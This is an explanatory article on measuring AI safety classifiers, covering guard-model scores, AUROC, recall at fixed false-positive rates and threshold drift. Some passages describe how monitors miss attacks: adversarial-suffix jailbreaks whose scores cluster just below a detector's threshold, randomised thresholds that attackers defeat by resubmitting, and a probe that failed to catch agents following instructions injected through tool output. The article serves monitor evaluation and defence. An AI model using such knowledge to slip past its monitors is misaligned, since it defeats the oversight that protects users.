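# Measuring safety classifiers: AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and performance at the deployed threshold

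## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and gives it a numerical score for harm. Companies that offer chatbots and other products built on large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to catch requests for dangerous help and responses that supply it. The developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags text that scores at or above it and lets the rest through. A flag may block the exchange, or it may only send the text to a more expensive check.

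A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag harmless text (a false alarm) or let harmful text through (a miss). Researchers usually measure how well the classifier's scores separate harmful from benign examples on a labelled test set. In deployment, the false alarms and misses come from applying one threshold to the deployment's own traffic. The central question is how much we can infer about those errors from the test-set results.

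### Before the model, after it, or inside it

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models trained or prompted to judge whether text is unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential one from Meta, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on prompts and responses that the company's red team had labelled. It classifies the user's prompt before the main model answers and the assistant's response afterwards, as separate tasks. The split matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo.

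An output classifier can assess a response before it is complete. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks inputs and another that filters the output as it streams. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that assesses the prompt first and then each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, so the surrounding software can cut off a response midway.

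The third place to look is inside the main model. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The main model computes them anyway, so only the probe adds computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors built on medium-sized language models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on the results when it put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

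### How text becomes a score

A guard model such as Llama Guard writes a word, "safe" or "unsafe", and a word is not a score. But before a language model writes anything it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The usual method takes the logits $z$ of the two label words and ignores the rest. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write it as

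$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}})}{\exp(z_{\text{unsafe}}) + \exp(z_{\text{safe}})}$$

The score is the probability of "unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe". It depends only on the difference between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit 2 higher than the "safe" logit gives 0.88.

Some sources use the raw probability of a label as the score, without normalising over the two labels. The model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* takes the probability of the first token directly. In *Tutorial*, a post by LuisVasquezBSC, a user of that model, the code reads the probability of "unsafe" over the whole vocabulary and gives an exchange about how to kill a process in Linux a score of about 0.00004. Raw and normalised scores can differ. For example, if "unsafe" has probability 0.06, "safe" has 0.02 and other words share the remaining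 0.92, the raw score is 0.06 and the normalised score is 0.75. The gap is usually small in practice because models that have to answer with one of two labels put nearly all their probability on those labels, as Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) observed in *Reasoning's Razor*. Still, a threshold chosen for one kind of score may not suit the other.

Some guard models output a score instead of a label word. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard with a linear head, a single layer of weights that turns the model's final hidden state into a probability of "unsafe". The linear head was chosen for streaming, because one pass with it scores every prefix of a response, while generating a label after every token would multiply the computation. Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard to output a risk score from 0 to 100. Asking an ordinary model to state its confidence in words works less well.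 When Chegini and colleagues tried it, recall fell to zero on several datasets at a 1% false-positive rate. A likely reason is that stated confidences bunch at a few round values, so the threshold can't be finely adjusted near the top of the range.

For a probe the arithmetic is simpler still. The plainest version multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by learned weights $w$, averages over the $n$ tokens, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

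$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

One harmful paragraph in a very long prompt can have little effect on the average score, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and at some threshold the classifier flags 500 of the harmful ones and 10 of the benign ones. Each prompt falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is harmful or benign and whether the classifier flagged it.

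| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign | 10 (false positives) | 990 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| Total | 510 | 1,490 | 2,000 |

*Recall*, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful examples that the system flags, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign examples that it flags, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here 500 of 510, or 98%. *Prevalence* is the share of all examples that are harmful, here 50%.

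Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so the mix of harmful and benign prompts does not affect them. It does affect precision, which is calculated from a column and so combines both rows. The 98% above depends heavily on the test set having equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and it would fall sharply on traffic where harm is rare. The mix also affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which guard-model papers often report as their headline figure. F1 is 0.66 in this example.

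All four quantities also depend on what the evaluators label as positive, which varies even between papers that use the same terms. McKenzie and colleagues label "high-stakes" conversations as positive, including ordinary requests for medical advice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) label jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, and they caution that their recall measures attacks detected rather than harmful outputs prevented.

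### Moving the threshold

The table describes one threshold. A lower threshold would flag more of both the harmful and the benign prompts, given the same 2,000 prompts and the same scores. The counts below are invented, and the first row repeats the example.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 10 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 50 | 70% | 5% |
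| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 960 | 400 | 96% | 40% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the system flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the system flags everything. Scores that carry no information about harm give a straight diagonal between those corners, and better scores bend the curve towards the top left. An *operating point* is a point on the curve that gives the recall and false-positive rate at one threshold.

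A real curve can be much steeper than the invented one. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write out its reasoning before giving a safety verdict, and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labeled for toxicity. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 88.4% of the toxic prompts and flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. When they tightened the threshold to hold false positives to 5%, recall was 74.3%. It was 58.0% at 3% false positives and 27.3% at 1%. A reader who saw only the first of these results would think the classifier was a strong detector, but would probably not deploy the same classifier after seeing only the last.

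The acceptable threshold depends on what happens after a case is flagged. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe found 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. They judged this too low for a monitor that works alone and whose false alarms affect users directly. The same probe could run at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more, if it served as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues build that arrangement with two thresholds. Their system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and lets a language model decide the rest. In their tests, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, and the language model handled about 8% of the prompts.

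Some classifiers return only a yes or a no, so no curve can be drawn for them. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) criticises earlier moderation tools that do this, because whoever deploys them cannot set a threshold. The limitation is often in the software around the model. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *llama guard* describes a wrapper for Llama Guard that leaves the score field empty, though a score could be computed from the model's logits. Users get a single operating point, which the wrapper gives them no way to change.

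### Ranking, probability calibration and threshold setting

People who call a classifier "good" or "well calibrated" may mean any of several properties, and a classifier can have one without the others.

The ROC curve depends only on how a classifier ranks items, that is, on whether harmful items score higher than benign ones. ShieldGemma's scoring formula, for example, divides the log-likelihoods of the two answers by a temperature before converting them to a probability. With the formula's other smoothing constant at zero, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.81 and a score of 0.80 into 0.67. Every score changes except one of exactly 0.5, but the items stay in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. However, a system with its threshold fixed at 0.9 would stop flagging the first item.

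Probability calibration is the match between a classifier's scores and the actual frequency of harm. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related property on nine guard models and twelve datasets, namely whether a model's confidence in its chosen label matches how often that label is right. The paper measured this with the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and several models put most of their predictions between 90% and 100% confidence. On prompts from jailbreak attacks,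 WildGuard's labels were mostly right, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. Newer work trains for calibration directly; *ProbGuard* (2026) reports an average calibration error 71.9% below that of the best earlier method it compared. Better calibration helps anyone who wants to read the score as a risk, but it does not by itself improve how well the score ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

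Thresholds are often set by habit. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes that guard models usually run at 0.5. For two of the three models in its threshold test, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked near 0.1, so the results at 0.5 understated how well their scores ranked harmful content above harmless content. Choosing a better threshold does not always restore performance, though. Ding and colleagues labelled the same prompts under a strict, a moderate and a loose definition of harm, and chose a new threshold for each. The F1 of one guard, Qwen3Guard, still fell by 19.2% from the strict definition to the loose one. Part of that drop occurs because the loose definition halves the share of harmful items, from 50% to 25%, which itself lowers F1. The rest would have to come from how the model ranks the prompts, which a new threshold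 cannot change.

Tehabsim and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ranking failures and operating-point failures in a study of detectors that read a model's internal signals. Their example is SAA, a family of jailbreaks that attach an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. A detector called HiddenDetect, applied to Llama 3, scored most of these attacks below benign prompts, so any threshold low enough to catch them would flag nearly everything. A second detector, MTK, ranked the same family well on Llama 2, where a random attack outscored a random benign prompt 94% of the time. But with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, MTK caught 11.4% of the attacks, because their scores were tightly clustered just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% caught all of them.

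Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds by scoring a set of benign prompts and choosing the value that 5% of them exceeded. This keeps the false-positive rate near 5% on similar prompts, but not necessarily on others. When they set MTK's threshold on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the language model it was monitoring.

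## AUROC as the probability of a correct ranking

A threshold that suits one set of prompts can fail on another, so researchers who compare classifiers often want a number that does not depend on any threshold. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. Draw one harmful example and one benign example at random from the test set. AUROC is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

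$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of the harmful example and $S^-$ is the score of the benign one. Scores that carry no information about harm give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that benign examples tend to score higher than harmful ones, and reversing the scores would raise it above 0.5.

### A calculation by hand

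Suppose four benign prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three harmful prompts score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Pairing each harmful prompt with each benign one gives 12 pairs. The harmful prompt at 0.3 outscores two of the benign prompts, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.8 outscores all four. The harmful prompt scores higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

The area under the ROC curve has the same value. As the threshold falls from above 0.8 to below 0.1, each harmful prompt it passes raises recall by 1/3, and each benign prompt it passes raises the false-positive rate by 1/4. The curve is therefore a staircase, and the area under it consists of four columns of width 1/4, one for each benign prompt. Each column's height is the share of harmful prompts that score higher than that benign prompt.

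| Benign prompt | Harmful prompts above it | Height of column | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 2/3 | 2/12 |
| 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | 3/12 |
| 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | 3/12 |

The areas add up to 9/12, because adding the columns is just another way of counting the pairs.

The same reasoning works for any classifier. The area under the curve is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, weighted equally. Setting the threshold at the score of a random benign example picks a false-positive rate uniformly from that range. Recall at that threshold is the chance that a random harmful example outscores the benign one, and averaging over the benign examples gives $P(S^+ > S^-)$. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives both interpretations of the area, and *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall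 Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives one from the other with calculus.

A tie between a harmful and a benign prompt counts as half a correct ranking. If the benign prompt at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, it would tie with a harmful prompt, and the count would be 9.5 of 12. Both prompts would cross the threshold together, so the curve would have a diagonal step there, and the triangle under it would add the half. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit default, points out that if ties count as full wins, a useless score no longer gets 0.5. A classifier that gave every prompt the same score would get 1.

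The convention also defines an AUROC for a classifier that returns only yes or no. With recall $t$ and false-positive rate $a$, the curve is two straight lines that meet at the single operating point, and the area under it is $(1 + t - a)/2$. This area adds no information to the operating point, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) advises against calculating AUROC for systems that output no scores.

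### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Like the ROC curve, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the temperature in ShieldGemma's formula therefore doesn't change AUROC, even when it pushes some scores below a fixed threshold.

Scores can also drift when the data change. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) describes how a model can have an equally good AUROC on its validation and test datasets even though the best threshold for the first works badly on the second. This can happen when all the scores move up or down together, so a stable AUROC doesn't show that a threshold still works.

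Changing the prevalence does not affect AUROC either. Suppose the test set held ten copies of each benign prompt. The harmful prompt would score higher in 90 of 120 pairs, which is again 0.75. Precision at a threshold of 0.6 would fall from 2 in 3 to 2 in 12, because ten benign prompts would now score 0.7. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing results across test sets with different mixtures, but it cannot be used to predict how many flags will be false. As Sameni notes, AUROC stays the same provided that the harmful and benign examples each keep the same distribution of scores. Real traffic may contain different benign prompts as well as more of them.

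Where an error occurs in the ranking doesn't affect AUROC either. *Resolving power* (2023) presents this as an advantage in a general reference measure. The smallest possible improvement to a ranking swaps two neighbouring examples that are in the wrong order, and every such swap adds the same amount to AUROC. The seven scores in the hand calculation allow two of these swaps. Swapping the benign 0.7 with the harmful 0.6 raises the number of correctly ranked pairs to 10 of 12, and so does swapping the benign 0.4 with the harmful 0.3. But the first swap raises the recall available with no false alarms from 1/3 to 2/3, while the second leaves it at 1/3. Only the first would help an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

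### Recall at a low false-positive rate

A standard model gives exact figures for how much recall can vary between classifiers with the same AUROC. Let the benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the harmful scores follow another with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model also applies to real scores without this shape if one order-preserving change would give it to them, since such a change does not alter the ROC curve.

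The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has mean $\mu$ and variance $1 + \sigma^2$. AUROC is the chance that the difference is positive. Writing $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

The threshold that flags 1% of benign examples is 2.326, because 1% of a standard bell curve lies above that value. Recall there is the share of harmful scores above 2.326:

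$$\text{recall at 1\% FPR} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 2.326}{\sigma}\right)$$

When the spreads are equal ($\sigma = 1$), an AUROC of 0.95 requires $\mu/\sqrt{2} = 1.645$, so $\mu = 2.326$. By coincidence, this harmful mean equals the threshold, so recall is 50%. An AUROC of 0.99 requires $\mu/\sqrt{2} = 2.326$, so $\mu = 3.290$. The harmful mean is then 0.964 above the threshold, and recall is 83%. In this case, raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the share of harmful examples missed from half to about a sixth.

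With AUROC fixed at 0.95, recall still depends on the spread of the harmful scores. If their standard deviation is half that of the benign scores, $\mu$ must be $1.645 \times \sqrt{1.25} = 1.839$. The threshold is then 0.487 above the harmful mean, or 0.975 harmful standard deviations, and recall is 16.5%. If their standard deviation is twice that of the benign scores, $\mu$ must be $1.645 \times \sqrt{5} = 3.678$. The threshold is then 0.676 harmful standard deviations below the harmful mean, and recall is 75%.

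| Spread of harmful scores | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.95 | 16.5% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 97.7% |
| Equal | 0.95 | 50.0% | 75.2% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Double | 0.95 | 75.0% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 92.2% |

In all three rows, 5% of the pairs are in the wrong order, but which pairs are wrong depends on how spread out the harmful scores are. When they are widely spread, a few harmful examples score below nearly all the benign ones. These few account for much of the 5%, and most of the other harmful examples score well above the benign ones. When the harmful scores are tightly bunched, most of them are just below the highest benign scores, so a strict threshold misses them. A looser threshold catches nearly all of them, which is why the first row has the highest recall at a false-positive rate of 20%.

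A classifier with a higher AUROC can have much lower recall at 1% FPR. The half-spread classifier reaches only 48% recall with an AUROC of 0.98, while the double-spread classifier reaches 75% with an AUROC of 0.95. This can happen only when the two ROC curves cross, which is common. Hand cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues that found a classifier at least as good as the others at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

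The half-spread case also resembles the ToxicChat results of Chegini and colleagues' reasoning classifier. At false-positive rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, a bell-curve model with $\mu = 2.0$ and $\sigma = 0.54$ gives recall of 27%, 59% and 74%, each within about a percentage point of the measured figure. The model fits less well at the classifier's default threshold, giving 82% against a measured 88.4%. The fit is loose, with two adjustable numbers and four data points, but it suggests that a guard model's harmful scores could realistically have a narrow spread.

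*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) varies the same ratio of spreads in a simulation of model routing. The router predicts how likely each of several language models is to respond harmfully and sends the request to the one with the lowest predicted risk. The simulation holds AUROC at 0.80 and compares the router with the single safest model, chosen in hindsight. At a ratio of 0.25, the router produced slightly less harm than that model (a difference of 0.0095), and at a ratio of 4 it produced clearly more (0.0548). A wide spread hurt here, whereas it helps recall at 1% FPR. The likely reason is that a router always picks the lowest score, so it selects harmful cases that score very low. The simulation does not test a guard model's threshold, since the router has none, but it does support the general point that the shape of the score distributions can decide an outcome when AUROC is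 held constant.

### Limits that hold for any curve

The bell curves are only a model. Without any assumption about shape, one operating point still restricts AUROC a little. Suppose recall is $t$ at a false-positive rate of $a$. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, so to the left of $a$ the curve lies between 0 and $t$, and to the right of $a$ it lies between $t$ and 1. The smallest possible area has height 0 over the first stretch, of width $a$, and height $t$ over the second, of width $1-a$. The largest has heights $t$ and 1. Therefore

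$$t(1-a) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; ta + (1-a)$$

Sameni also gives the smallest and largest AUROC possible for a given operating point. Their midpoint is $(1+t-a)/2$, which is also the AUROC of a yes-or-no classifier under the tie convention.

With $t = 0$ and $a = 0.01$, the upper limit is 0.99. A classifier can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and catch no harmful prompts at any false-positive rate below 1%. For example, among 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, ten benign prompts could score highest, followed by all the harmful prompts and then the other 990 benign ones. The harmful prompt scores higher in 990,000 of the million harmful-benign pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags the ten highest-scoring benign prompts, which is a false-positive rate of 1%.

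Rearranging the upper limit shows that recall at a false-positive rate of $a$ must be at least $1 - (1-\text{AUROC})/a$. At a 1% false-positive rate, this guarantees some recall only if AUROC exceeds 0.99. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees 50% recall, and 0.999 guarantees 90%. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, even an AUROC of 0.999 doesn't guarantee any recall.

On one family of attacks, MTK, the jailbreak detector in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, had a recall of 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. Its measured AUROC was 0.94, close to 0.952, the largest value compatible with that recall and false-positive rate.

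A curve that stays this low and then rises steeply has a dent in it, and Hand describes a way to remove dents. The operator takes two thresholds, one on either side of the dent, and chooses between them at random for each item. This can produce any operating point on the straight line between them. For MTK, the operator could use the lower threshold, which catches every attack at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, and flag a random 71% of the items that exceed it. That would keep the false-positive rate at 5.4% and raise recall from 11.4% to 71%. However, the operator would have to know about the dent beforehand, and here only the labelled attacks reveal it. Random decisions also work poorly for security, because an attacker can resubmit a blocked prompt and may get it through.

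For concave ROC curves, which have no dents, AUROC sets a tighter lower limit on recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR). In the worst case, the curve rises in a straight line from the origin to 100% recall and then stays flat. If it reaches 100% at an FPR of $w$, the area lost is a triangle of size $w/2$, so $w = 2(1-\text{AUROC})$. At an AUROC of 0.99, this curve reaches 100% recall at 2% FPR, and its recall at 1% FPR is 50%. At an AUROC of 0.95, it reaches 100% recall at 10% FPR, and its recall at 1% FPR is only 10%. Even for concave curves, the AUROC values that papers commonly report are therefore consistent with a wide range of recall at low FPR.

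*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a more extreme but less clean example. Gao trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and gave each test case ten attempts. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. With its threshold fixed in advance to raise false alarms on 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong. The AUROC was measured over attempts and the detection rate over cases, so the shape of the ROC curve does not fully explain the gap between them. The test also had two fewer harmful cases than the study's preset minimum of 40.

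### Hand's objection

AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates, but no deployment runs at all of them, so the average may not reflect how well a classifier performs in use. Hand considered how serious each kind of error is, and concluded that AUROC is "fundamentally incoherent" as a measure of classification performance.

His argument starts with an operator who pays for errors. Let $c$ be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. At $c = 0.5$ the two cost the same, and at $c = 0.9$ a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. With prevalence $\pi$, the average loss at threshold $T$ is proportional to

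$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(T)) + (1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(T)$$

An operator who knows $c$ picks the threshold that minimizes the loss. If the score distributions are smooth and the ROC curve is concave, a fraction $c$ of the items scoring exactly at that threshold are benign. For example, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then $c = 0.9$, and the operator should flag every item with at least a 10% chance of being harmful.

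Often nobody knows $c$ when the evaluation takes place. A reasonable response is to average the smallest loss over a range of plausible values, and Hand showed that AUROC amounts to one such average. Let $f^+$ and $f^-$ be the densities of the harmful and benign scores. Weight each threshold $T$ by how often the classifier gives that score to any item, harmful or benign, which is $\pi f^+(T) + (1-\pi) f^-(T)$. At each threshold use the value of $c$ for which that threshold is best, which is $(1-\pi) f^-(T)$ divided by the same sum. The sum cancels, and the average loss is

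$$L = \pi(1-\pi)\int \left[f^-(T)\,(1-\text{TPR}(T)) + f^+(T)\,\text{FPR}(T)\right] dT$$

Each of the two terms integrates to the chance that a random benign example outscores a random harmful one, so

$$L = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

On a given test set, then, ranking classifiers by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average loss. Hand objects that the weights in the average come from the classifier's own scores, so two classifiers are judged under different assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. That depends on the deployment and stays the same whichever classifier the operator installs. Hand compares the practice to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller.

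For example, two classifiers, A and B, might each give only two scores, high and low, on a test set where half the items are harmful. A gives the high score to 75% of harmful items and 25% of benign ones. B gives it to 50% of harmful items and no benign ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. For A, Hand's formula puts half the weight on a false alarm being three times as bad as a miss, and half on the reverse. For B, it puts a quarter of the weight on misses not mattering at all and three quarters on a miss being twice as bad as a false alarm.

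Which of the two classifiers is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. B is better whenever a false alarm is worse than a miss. A is better when a miss is between one and three times as bad as a false alarm, and above three times, neither classifier improves on flagging everything. If harmful items made up 1% of traffic instead of half, B would be better until a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

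Hand's replacement, the H-measure, uses the same cost weights for every classifier. The default weight is $6c(1-c)$, known as the Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. The H-measure compares the average smallest loss $L_H$ under these weights with the loss $L_{\max}$ of scores that carry no information:

$$H = 1 - \frac{L_H}{L_{\max}}$$

H runs from 0 for useless scores to 1 for perfect ones. Classifier A gets 0.29 and classifier B gets 0.35. Hand also uses real data to compare two models that predict which bank customers will be good risks. One has the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other has the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models are barely better than chance and the dataset is small, so the example shows only that the two measures can disagree.

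One drawback of the H-measure is that it changes with prevalence, which Hand considers unavoidable in a measure of loss. He also calls the default Beta(2,2) weights arbitrary and recommends that anyone who knows more about how bad each error is use other weights and report the default result alongside. A developer who screens for help with biological weapons is unlikely to consider a miss and a false alarm about equally bad. For cases where misses are worse, Hand suggests weights that peak where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, but that ratio may still be far too low for this developer.

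### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, agree with Hand that the weights on costs should not depend on the classifier, but they reject the premise that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. Operators may not know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one later. For example, operators habitually run guard models at 0.5 instead of choosing a threshold based on the costs.

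In their alternative, the costs and the threshold vary independently. Every value of $c$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. To get a threshold, one picks a test item at random and uses its score. If harmful and benign items count equally, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

on a scale where uninformative scores give 0.5. AUROC is then a linear function of the average loss, with the same distribution of costs for every classifier. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.25, because a random threshold is often a bad one. On the seven scores from the start of this section there are eight places to put a threshold. Averaging the miss rate and the false-positive rate at each of them, and then averaging the eight results, gives 0.39. The formula gives 0.375, and a correction for small samples, which Flach and colleagues also derive, accounts for the difference.

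They find the H-measure less novel than Hand suggests because it is a variant of an existing measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots the smallest achievable loss against the operating conditions. They also see no stronger justification for weighting costs by Beta(2,2) than for weighting them all equally.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, responded with a version of the objection that does not mention costs. Once scores are converted into the probabilities of harm they imply, an operator's beliefs about which probability will be the threshold should not depend on the classifier. But the thresholds in the reply come from each classifier's own scores, so their distribution on the probability scale differs between classifiers.

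Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede that AUROC is coherent in one situation. A fraud team, for example, may be able to investigate only a fixed share of transactions, so it flags the highest-scoring ones up to that share. It then makes sense for the probability threshold to differ between classifiers. But AUROC still treats every share as equally likely, so flagging almost everything gets as much weight as flagging almost nothing. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call this inappropriate for most practical purposes. If the team knows its capacity, it can instead count the fraudulent transactions among those it flags.

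For safety classifiers, each side seems right about the weakness in the other's argument. Operators often use thresholds that are far from the best, as Flach and colleagues argue, but they do not choose them at random from all the scores. If they did, half of the thresholds would flag more than half of the traffic, and no chatbot could run that way. The dispute does not affect the definition at the start of this section. Flach and colleagues say explicitly that AUROC is coherent as the probability of a correct ranking, and Hand criticizes its use as an average of performance in operation.

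Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give a more general account that connects several common metrics to the expected loss under different ways of choosing a threshold. They advise evaluators to start with what they know about the operating conditions, apply the threshold-choosing methods that fit, and compare the losses. A team with a fixed limit on its false-positive rate already knows much about its operating conditions and can measure recall at that limit. If the limit is still uncertain, the team can average recall over only the range of rates it might use, which is called partial AUROC.

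## Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, also written recall at 1% FPR or TPR@1%FPR, is the fraction of harmful prompts a classifier catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 1% of benign prompts. It is useful to a team that can accept that many false alarms. Suppose a test set has 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts. A rate of 1% allows ten false alarms, so the threshold is the tenth-highest benign score, which is the 99th percentile. Recall is the number of harmful prompts that score at or above that threshold, divided by 1,000.

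For a general rate $a$ and $n$ benign examples, let $k$ be $a \times n$ rounded down. The threshold $T_a$ is the $k$-th highest benign score, the $(1-a)$ quantile, and

$$\text{recall at } a = P(S^+ \ge T_a)$$

If $k$ is zero, as it is at a 1% false-positive rate for any set of fewer than 100 benign examples, the threshold must be above every benign score. The rule can also allow a range of thresholds. If the tenth benign prompt scores 0.91 and the eleventh 0.88, any threshold between them flags the same ten benign prompts, but a lower threshold in that range may catch a few more harmful ones. The difference is usually trivial in a large test set.

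### Test-set thresholds and locked thresholds

Like AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. It still uses a threshold, but the calculation finds one from the labelled benign examples in the test set, so nobody has to supply it. A deployer has no labelled examples of future traffic, so they set the threshold on a calibration set (benign examples gathered beforehand) and keep it when new data arrive. The false-positive rate that this locked threshold produces on the new data (the realised rate) may differ from the rate it was set for (the nominal rate).

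The bell-curve model from the previous section shows how much the two measurements can differ. In this example, the spreads are equal and the AUROC is 0.99, so recall at 1% FPR is 83%. The threshold stays fixed at 2.326 while every score, harmful and benign, shifts by half a standard deviation.

| Scores on the new data | Recall at 1% FPR, threshold reset | Recall at locked threshold | Realised FPR |
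|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83% | 83% | 1.0% |
| All higher by 0.5 | 83% | 93% | 3.4% |
| All lower by 0.5 | 83% | 68% | 0.2% |

Recall at 1% FPR stays the same because the calculation moves the threshold along with the scores. When the threshold is locked, recall can rise or fall. The 93% recall in the second row is not an improvement, because false alarms have more than tripled. Recall at a locked threshold therefore means little without the realised false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues observed such a shift when the threshold they set on Dolly for a 5% false-positive rate produced at least twice that rate on ToxicChat.

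Recall with a reset threshold measures how well the classifier could do on these data with a correctly chosen threshold, which makes it a fair way to compare two classifiers. Recall at a locked threshold also reflects any error in choosing the threshold.

### Related measures

*False-positive rate at 95% recall* is the share of benign examples flagged when the threshold is set so that 95% of harmful examples score at or above it. Chegini and colleagues note that it is a standard metric among researchers who build detectors for inputs unlike a model's training data. It can rank classifiers in the opposite order from recall at 1% FPR, as it does for the three bell-curve classifiers with an AUROC of 0.95.

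| Spread of harmful scores | Recall at 1% FPR | FPR at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Equal | 50.0% | 24.8% |
| Double | 75.0% | 34.9% |

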